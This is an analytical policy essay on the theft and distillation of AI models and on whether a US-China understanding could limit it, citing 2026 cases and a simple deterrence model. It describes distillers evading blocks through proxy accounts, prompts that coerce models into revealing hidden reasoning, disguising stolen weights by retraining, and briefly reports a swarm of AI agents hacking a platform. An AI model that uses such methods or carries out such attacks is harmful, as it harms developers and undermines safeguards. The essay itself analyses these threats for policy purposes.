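The target of a model theft is usually a private company, so its government may depend on the company to notice the theft and report it. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that, early in 2023, a hacker had got into an internal forum where employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, discussed their work. Executives had told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. The hacker had not reached the systems where the company built its models, and the executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign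 government. They may have been right, but they did not consult the agencies best placed to check.

The law does not always require a company to disclose the theft of a model. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company may also keep quiet for fear of losing customers or investors, and a government that learns of a theft from a secret source has reason to keep quiet to protect that source.

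Wasil and colleagues found serious gaps in how the US government would detect such threats. They recommended regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors stationed inside the companies, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Without such channels, a government has trouble enforcing any bargain about models. The real rates are unknown, but if developers noticed half of all successful thefts and reported half of those, their government would hear of only a quarter and would still have to work out who was responsible.

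### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, the defendant in the main American prosecution for stealing AI secrets, never took a model's weights, as far as the charges show. He joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he began copying files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. The files described the chips, hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models.

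Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and that prosecutors later put the number above 1,000. The account was on Google's cloud service. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in Shanghai that proposed in its documents to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs.

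Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding explained it away. It discovered the main thefts at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. This was nineteen months after the first upload. Ding exposed himself because he wanted to sell what he had, whereas an intelligence service would not have needed to pitch to investors.

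In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him on all the espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and thought that Ding had at most intended "to make money off the Chinese government".

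Ding's theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding received one day less than a year in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

The case shows how hard it can be to attribute theft to a state. Prosecutors had the defendant, his files, his company's plans and his application to a Chinese government talent programme, but they still could not convince the judge that he meant to help the Chinese state. A criminal court requires far more proof than a foreign ministry does, but a government accused of breaking a promise about AI theft would readily cite such a ruling.

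The US government then tried a penalty that did not require proof of a state role. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had invested in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing.

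In another case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced charges in February 2026 against three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other firms and sending confidential data to places that included Iran (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). The secrets concerned phone processors, not AI models, and the case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

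Prosecutors can charge insiders only if they take something the law protects. An engineer who moves to a rival company brings years of experience, including a memory of which experiments failed. Trade secret law generally protects specific confidential information but not general skill, so a state could gain a lot just by paying people to change jobs.

### Is distillation theft?

In distillation, a rival uses an ordinary account to send the model a large set of prompts and saves the answers. It discards the poor ones and trains its own "student" model to answer in the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A student trained on a competitor's answers may be weak on anything the prompts did not cover.

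Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful for training a student model, because it can learn the steps as well as the result. Many developers therefore hide the full reasoning from customers. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade news site, describes a Google case study of "reasoning trace coercion", the use of prompts to try to force the company's Gemini model to print its whole reasoning process.

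In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts.

The White House also made the accusation on 23 April. In a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks to make models reveal proprietary information. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Kratsios thought the copies could appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost and lose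 their guardrails in the process. A day earlier, according to CNAS, a House of Representatives committee had unanimously approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, published a much more detailed accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

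They also said the companies bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case the American side was tampering with them.

Some details in the agencies' account are careless. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those models, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek kept updating its models, which may explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors do not refute the main charge, which fits what the companies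 reported, but the agencies published too little evidence for outsiders to test it.

The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it does not say that Beijing ordered or paid for them. Under the terms of the 2015 pledge, a government that knows what its companies are doing and ignores it has arguably neither conducted nor "knowingly supported" theft. Even if every statement in the advisory is true, it does not establish that China broke the pledge.

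Beijing rejected the charge the next day. According to the Associated Press (AP) report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the foreign ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Lim and Kok (2026) noted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the accusation "groundless". In the remarks AP reported, the ministry did not address any particular company or model.

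The case for calling distillation theft rests on the deception and the scale. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to get around a ban knows that the seller would refuse it, and what it takes was expensive to produce. The case is weaker because the distiller usually pays for answers that the developer sells to the public. American developers' terms generally let customers own the answers but forbid them to train competing models on them. The agencies themselves called distillation legitimate in AI research, and described the unauthorised access as a violation of the companies' terms of use. *USA* (2026), a news agency report published in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, also judged distillation's legal status less clear than that of ordinary trade secret theft. Critics add that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

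Breach of contract, and in many cases fraud, seems the safest description. "Theft" is a better word when someone uses deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that a model's developer had hidden, since that comes closer to taking a secret.

Distillation also leaves the victim with more options than theft of the weights does. A distiller needs access again each time a better model appears, and the developer can close its accounts or, as the agencies recommended, subtly alter replies to suspected distillers so that they gain less. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". He was too confident, because a company can add its own research to what it copies. But a distiller can lose future access, which gives the victim some leverage.

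### Watching a rival without taking anything

A government may want to know how capable a rival's next model is, when it will be ready and whether the army will get it first. Anyone can find some of the answers, because satellites can photograph data centres and companies publish test results when they release a model. Finding out what a developer is testing internally is much harder.

Spying on a rival's AI progress, like spying on its missile sites, may reassure both sides. A government that wrongly believes its rival is months from a decisive lead may rush out an unsafe system or try to sabotage the rival's, and accurate information could correct that belief. But it could also show that the rival really is ahead, which would give the government more reason to steal the rival's model. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is stronger for AI.

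The more practical difficulty is that watching and stealing can look the same. An agent who reads a laboratory's internal test results may also be able to reach its training code, and an intruder who enters the network to check on progress can return for the model's weights. A victim that finds the intruder cannot tell whether the aim was to watch or to steal. Only methods that stay outside the laboratory and its network, such as satellite photography, avoid this problem.

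### Could a developer keep a state out?

A 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and graded attackers in five classes, from amateurs to a leading cyber power that makes the theft a top priority, with perhaps a thousand specialists and a billion dollars. The study concluded that developers could not yet reliably protect against the highest class, and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

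Anthropic set its own security target below that level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter security with more than 100 separate controls. These were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance by compromising an insider. Other developers have said less about which attackers they expect to stop.

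Anthropic limits outgoing network traffic, which slows theft because model files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. A thief would need about 22 hours to copy it over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the copy takes about three months, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an insider who can copy the file to a pocket-sized portable drive.

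Attackers are also getting stronger. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026, a swarm of 700 autonomous AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No state was behind the attack, but it suggests that an intelligence service with good models may no longer need a thousand specialists, and that RAND's estimate of what an attack requires may already be out of date.

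### What nobody can yet detect

No government or major developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the skilled, persistent hacking groups that usually work for states, though it often saw companies and researchers trying to extract its models' abilities. This is only mildly reassuring, because it covers only the attacks Google noticed, and Google would be most likely to miss the best operations.

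It is also unclear how anyone would recognise a stolen model in use. If the thief sold access to it, the owner could compare its answers with the original's or look for a hidden pattern planted in advance, but the thief could retrain the model slightly to disguise it. Chinese models have occasionally identified themselves as ChatGPT or Claude, but this is weak evidence of theft because they could have picked up those names from the large amount of ChatGPT and Claude output on the web.

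An intelligence service would probably not sell access to a stolen model. It could run the model on a closed network, where no outsider can query it, and use it to write software or plan operations. A stolen aircraft design eventually becomes an aircraft that others can photograph, but the victim of a model theft might see only a sudden improvement in its rival's work, which good engineering could also explain.

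## Would a tacit or an explicit understanding limit model theft better?

The simplest limit on AI espionage would be a promise that neither state's intelligence services will copy the weights of the other's frontier models. No government seems to have proposed this publicly, and most writing on AI agreements is about safety or limits on training. Judging how the promise would work therefore means extrapolating from Lipson's theory, the record of other limits on spying, and what the United States and China told each other in 2026.

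The rule is deliberately narrow, covering copying but not distillation, watching or hiring a rival's engineers. Unlike the 2015 pledge, it applies whatever the thief's motive, so an intelligence service could not excuse itself by saying it took the model for the army. The rule would benefit American companies more than Chinese ones, which have less to protect because they publish the weights of many of their best models. Beijing would probably want something in return.

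### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The dispute over copied models intensified before the talks began. In July, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would investigate whether Chinese developers had distilled American models. He added that it could impose sanctions if it found them "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

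The columnist Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), listed three items on the agenda for September: joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, a proposal that laboratories police themselves and share data on threats, and the American allegations of distillation. Khalid called the allegations a "grievance" that could spoil the rest. Two days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that Washington was willing to talk about risks it shared with China. The first session then took place within a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

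China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its official list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Under the seventh item, the two countries will establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents. The list does not mention model theft, distillation or espionage. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which describes both governments' statements, also mentions no promise about theft, though a short news report could have left one out.

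The two sides use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses the term "AI".

Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

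As Bessent explained it, each government would use the channel to warn the other about its own models. A complaint about theft fits awkwardly there because it is an accusation. But a government could report that an uncontrolled copy of an American or Chinese model, perhaps without its safeguards, was in the other country. That would be a safety warning as well as a complaint, and the recipient could act on it without admitting anything.

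No public report seems to mention a separate session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same television interview. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not.

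Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, records no agreement on military AI, only Xi's view that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations, so the omission may be deliberate. It does not mention model theft. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

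The understanding on military AI resembles a private oral promise that one party has made public. Beijing can keep it, reinterpret it or deny it existed. It suggests that the presidents are willing to discuss limits on AI, but it would be a poor model for a rule that depends on exact words. Spying may also be harder for them to raise. Bessent said they did not discuss allegations of a relationship between Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the spying claim groundless.

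### One rule in four forms

The two governments could establish the rule against copying weights through conduct, a private conversation between leaders, a published political commitment, or a ratified treaty with verification. The judgements in the table are inferences from earlier cases.

| | Tacit rule | Private oral promise | Published commitment | Verified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | Low | Moderate, but memories may differ | High if drafted well | Highest |
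| Speed | Slow to form | One meeting | Weeks | Probably years |
| Domestic approval | Intelligence chiefs | Leaders | Leaders | Legislatures, including two-thirds of US senators present |
| Deniability of the bargain | Complete | High | None | None |
| Detection of breaches | Victim's own work | Victim's own work | Victim's own work | Victim's own work, plus inspections |
| Cost of being caught | Retaliation | Retaliation and lost trust between leaders | Retaliation and public disgrace | Retaliation, greater disgrace and any agreed penalties |

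A tacit rule needs no negotiation, but this saves less time than one might expect, because each side has to notice the other's restraint, and a service that doesn't steal a model gives no sign of holding back. Restraint is much easier to notice in Downs and Rocke's example of armies that refrain from using chemical weapons, because soldiers know whether they have been gassed. An oral promise could be faster, since the presidents met three times between May and November 2026.

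The treaty is the slowest option by far. The 2015 pledge took a few weeks to negotiate, while SALT II took seven years and never won the Senate's approval. A treaty on model weights would also need definitions of "frontier" and "copy" that still work after several generations of models. Negotiators could avoid defining "frontier" by protecting all unpublished weights, but that would cover many models no intelligence service wants.

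The form of the understanding has little effect on deniability, since a state whose contractor steals a model can deny involvement even if it has ratified a treaty.

### A theft discovered five months later

Suppose that in January a contractor for one state's intelligence service copies a frontier model from a company in the other state. The company finds signs of the transfer in June, after the contractor has had five months to use the model and pass copies on. Its logs show when the file left and which stolen password the intruder used. A secret source tells the victim's government about the contractor's link to the service, but nobody has a document ordering the theft.

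The victim has the same evidence under all four forms. It can probably prove that someone copied the model and when. It can make a strong case against the contractor if it is willing to reveal some of its intelligence, and a weaker one against the state.

If the rule is tacit, the victim cannot accuse the other government of breaking a promise. It can demand an end to the intrusions, as it could without any rule, and it can charge the contractor with a crime, impose sanctions or resume its own attempts to copy the other side's models. But the accused state may not realize that it has broken a rule. It could see the charges as the normal response to a caught spy and the renewed attempts as proof that the victim never held back.

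A private oral promise lets the victim's leader telephone the other leader, ask for an explanation, and demand that the service drop the contractor, destroy the copies and say who else received them. The accused leader may answer that he promised only to restrain his own services and had never heard of this contractor. He might still quietly meet some of the demands, because the exchange is private. Israel returned some documents after Pollard's arrest, but the victim of a model theft cannot check whether the other state has deleted its copies. If the victim publicised the broken promise, it would also reveal the promise it had made itself.

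Under a published commitment, the victim can quote the text, tie sanctions to a specific broken promise, and ask allies to support its complaint, as several did over APT10 in 2018. The strength of its case depends on the drafting. If the text forbids each government to "knowingly support" theft, the accused state will say it did not know. If the text covers anyone who works for an intelligence service, the victim has to prove only the working relationship. If it also requires each government to investigate credible complaints within, say, thirty days, failing to investigate becomes a separate breach, which the victim could prove without revealing its source.

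A treaty would let the victim take the case to a dispute body or ask to inspect the contractor's computers. If the treaty had only two parties, the general law of treaties would also let the victim suspend it after a serious breach by the other. But a treaty would not automatically settle who was responsible. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a private contractor's conduct counts as the state's only in certain circumstances, mainly when he acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Unless the treaty sets an easier test, the missing order matters as much in June as it would without a treaty. An inspection might find little, since the contractor could have moved the file to a portable drive at any time since January.

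None of the four forms can recover the stolen model. A promise can help the victim in this case only by deterring the next theft or by persuading the other government to restrict the copies.

### When no promise is strong enough

A state keeps its promise not to steal when G ≤ p(L + R), and a very valuable model makes G, the gain from stealing, large. Suppose G is 30 and L, the future cooperation at stake, is 12. Let R, the reputation at stake, be 2 for a tacit rule, 3 for an oral promise, 5 for a published commitment and 8 for a treaty. Even if every theft were detected and recognised as a breach, so that p was 1, the state would lose at most 20, under the treaty, so it would steal the model under any of the four.

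Better security changes this by making the theft less likely to succeed. If s is the chance of success, the expected gain falls to sG, and the condition becomes

sG ≤ p(L + R)

The next table assumes that a victim discovers half of all attempts, or 60 per cent under a treaty with inspections. It also assumes that other states, or the other leader for an oral promise, would accept 40 to 80 per cent of those discoveries as breaches, depending on how clear the rule is. For simplicity, failed attempts are as likely to be discovered as successful ones. All the numbers are invented.

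| Form | p | Expected cost of trying | Highest s at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit rule | 0.20 | 2.8 | 9% |
| Oral promise | 0.30 | 4.5 | 15% |
| Published commitment | 0.35 | 6.0 | 20% |
| Verified treaty | 0.48 | 9.6 | 32% |

A treaty can work with weaker security than the other forms need, but it still fails if a thief has an even chance of success. Better security also makes discovery more likely. If improved monitoring let the victim discover 80 per cent of attempts instead of half, the expected loss from breaking the published commitment would rise to about 9.5, almost the same as for the treaty. Developers could install that monitoring without anyone else's consent.

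The result is worse if the thief thinks one model will decide the contest over AI, because L then falls to zero. The treaty would then hold only if fewer than 13 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the published commitment only if fewer than 6 per cent did.

RAND concluded in 2024 that developers could not keep out a leading cyber power. If that is still true, s is high for the attackers that matter most, and no promise, tacit or explicit, would protect a model they wanted this badly. A promise could still help protect models that are valuable but not decisive, or restrain an intelligence service that would have to take its best people off other work to steal one. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen frontier weights, which may mean that G is lower than pessimists fear, although thefts may also have gone undetected.

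### The case for leaving it unsaid

The reasons Lipson gives for states choosing informal agreements all favour a tacit rule. Neither government has to admit that it tries to steal models, no legislature has to vote on it, and both governments can adjust the rule as the technology changes. Lipson did not write about AI, but these reasons apply to model weights at least as well as to Cold War secrets.

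*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers a more recent argument for restraint without an agreement. It claims that rival states already deter each other from trying to dominate through AI because each could sabotage the other's projects, a situation it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The argument concerns sabotage rather than the copying of weights, but it requires each side to know roughly what the other is building so that it can tell when to act. A rule against copying weights would therefore have to let states monitor each other's AI projects.

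Some former American officials value official talks for a similar reason. They told the South China Morning Post that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If talks supply some of the information that governments would otherwise spy for, they could make a limit on spying easier to accept, but they could also show each country's intelligence service where to spy.

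The best objection to a tacit rule is that neither side can see the other's restraint. A supporter could reply that each government can show its limits by what it punishes. If Washington ignored ordinary surveillance but responded severely whenever someone stole model weights, Beijing would eventually infer where the limit was.

The reply is sound in principle, but the United States has not behaved that way. It paused sanctions over the Salt Typhoon intrusion, but sanctioned Zhisuan over files about data centres and threatened sanctions over distillation. These responses would give an official in Beijing no reason to think that Washington regards model weights as special. Washington could become more consistent, but it can't demonstrate how it responds to model theft until someone steals a model and gets caught.

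### The case for a treaty

The main attractions of a treaty are verification and durability. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance is a weak basis for a rule meant to outlast both men's time in office. A treaty would also bind the next president, unless that president withdrew from it.

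"An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (2025) has the most detailed plan for verifying an AI treaty. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead an agreement to limit the size of training runs and certain kinds of research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The paper concedes that advances in AI could make the plan less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

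Inspections of this kind could in theory help to find stolen models. Developers might give an inspection body a way of recognising their weights, and inspectors could look for matches in the data centres they visit. No source seems to describe how this would work under a treaty on theft. A thief could defeat a simple comparison of files by retraining the model slightly, which would alter the weights. A better comparison would require inspectors to handle both sides' secrets, which would make them attractive targets for spies.

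Running a stolen model also takes far less equipment than training a new one. A one-terabyte model just fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips, the most advanced kind that Bessent said China could buy under licence. The proposed treaty requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than sixteen of the slightly older H100 chips. That threshold is sensible for catching large training runs, but a stolen copy could run on a cluster too small to be monitored.

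A supporter of a treaty could answer that it could work without a way to find every copy. It could oblige each state to protect its own models, make theft a crime, and prosecute or extradite thieves. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which took effect in 1987, imposes similar duties and requires members to help recover stolen material. Under such a treaty, the victim in the contractor's case could demand his arrest without first proving that he had acted on orders. A state would be very reluctant to hand over someone who had worked for its intelligence service, but refusing would visibly breach the treaty.

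This is the best version of the treaty, and it depends more on cooperation between police forces than on inspections. It could deter freelance thieves but would do less to stop an intelligence service from ordering a theft. Its durability is also limited. The United States left both the ABM and INF treaties after giving six months' notice. Six months may be long enough for developers to improve their security, but a state that had decided to steal a model would have little reason to give notice first.

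The governments could work on verification before either wants a treaty. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined which areas of AI safety research rivals could share without giving away too much, and found verification among the more suitable. Joint work on testing would fit the dialogue that Bessent described, but the two countries would still go years without a rule against theft.

### The case for a few agreed words

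An explicit informal understanding would limit model theft better than a tacit one because there is no obvious line between watching, distilling and copying. Two intelligence services that never discussed the subject could each believe they were holding back while doing things the other found intolerable.

Khalid made a related argument about AI incidents. He wanted the governments to agree on conduct, such as which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what to do when an AI system does something neither government ordered. He did not propose a rule on model weights, but the same reasoning supports one, because each government would find it easier to comply with a limit on a specific act than to accept the other's general complaints.

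A rule that covers only weights would also avoid disputes over distillation, which the two sides are least likely to settle. A promise about distillation would produce many arguments like the one in July 2026, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with knowledge taken from Anthropic's Fable 5. Khalid objected that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 only fifteen days before Moonshot released K3, which he thought was too short a time to collect the answers and train on them. His objection is weaker than it looks, because if Anthropic restored access, it must have existed earlier. But Khalid was right that the administration had published no proof, and Moonshot credited its own design.

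The strongest objection is that the United States accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge within about three years. Chinese or American officials could break a promise about model weights too. A 2024 precedent on AI is not very encouraging either. Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but The Standard notes that little further cooperation followed.

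Much of the trouble with the 2015 understanding came from its wording. A rule against stealing model weights would not require the victim to prove a commercial purpose. If the victim has an 80 per cent chance of proving each element, reducing the number of elements from four to three raises its chance of proving them all from about 41 to 51 per cent. A duty to investigate would help further, because the victim could show a breach without proving who ordered the theft. Although these changes would make violations easier to recognise, they would not help the victim discover a theft in the first place.

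A pledge not to copy each other's unpublished models, even for military purposes, would restrict American agencies more than the 2015 pledge did. Khalid cites a report that the National Security Agency was preparing an Anthropic model for offensive cyber operations. An agency that uses AI this way will want to know what its rivals' models can do, and it may not want to promise not to copy their weights. The pledge would require little of Washington only while the best Chinese models remain open.

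A second objection is that a public ban on copying would seem to permit everything else. The United States calls distillation theft and would not want to sign a text that appeared to excuse it. The two governments could add a sentence stating that the ban does not imply acceptance of any other act. Some people would still infer acceptance, but the United States would lose little, since China already rejects its complaints about distillation.

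On balance, a short published commitment looks like the best of the four forms for this rule. It would be clearer than a tacit rule or an oral promise, and the leaders could agree on it far sooner than on a treaty. Its advantage over an oral promise is smaller than its advantage over a tacit rule. If either government refused to publish anything, a carefully worded private promise would still give the other something definite to complain about.

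The existing talks are not well suited to writing such a text. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to the two countries' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation turned to politics and trade, and Brookings warned that the same mismatch could recur. The 2026 dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, with the treasury secretary as the leading American voice. Writing a promise about weights would require intelligence officials, who would have to obey it, and engineers who could say what counts as a copy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but their agenda already includes tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.
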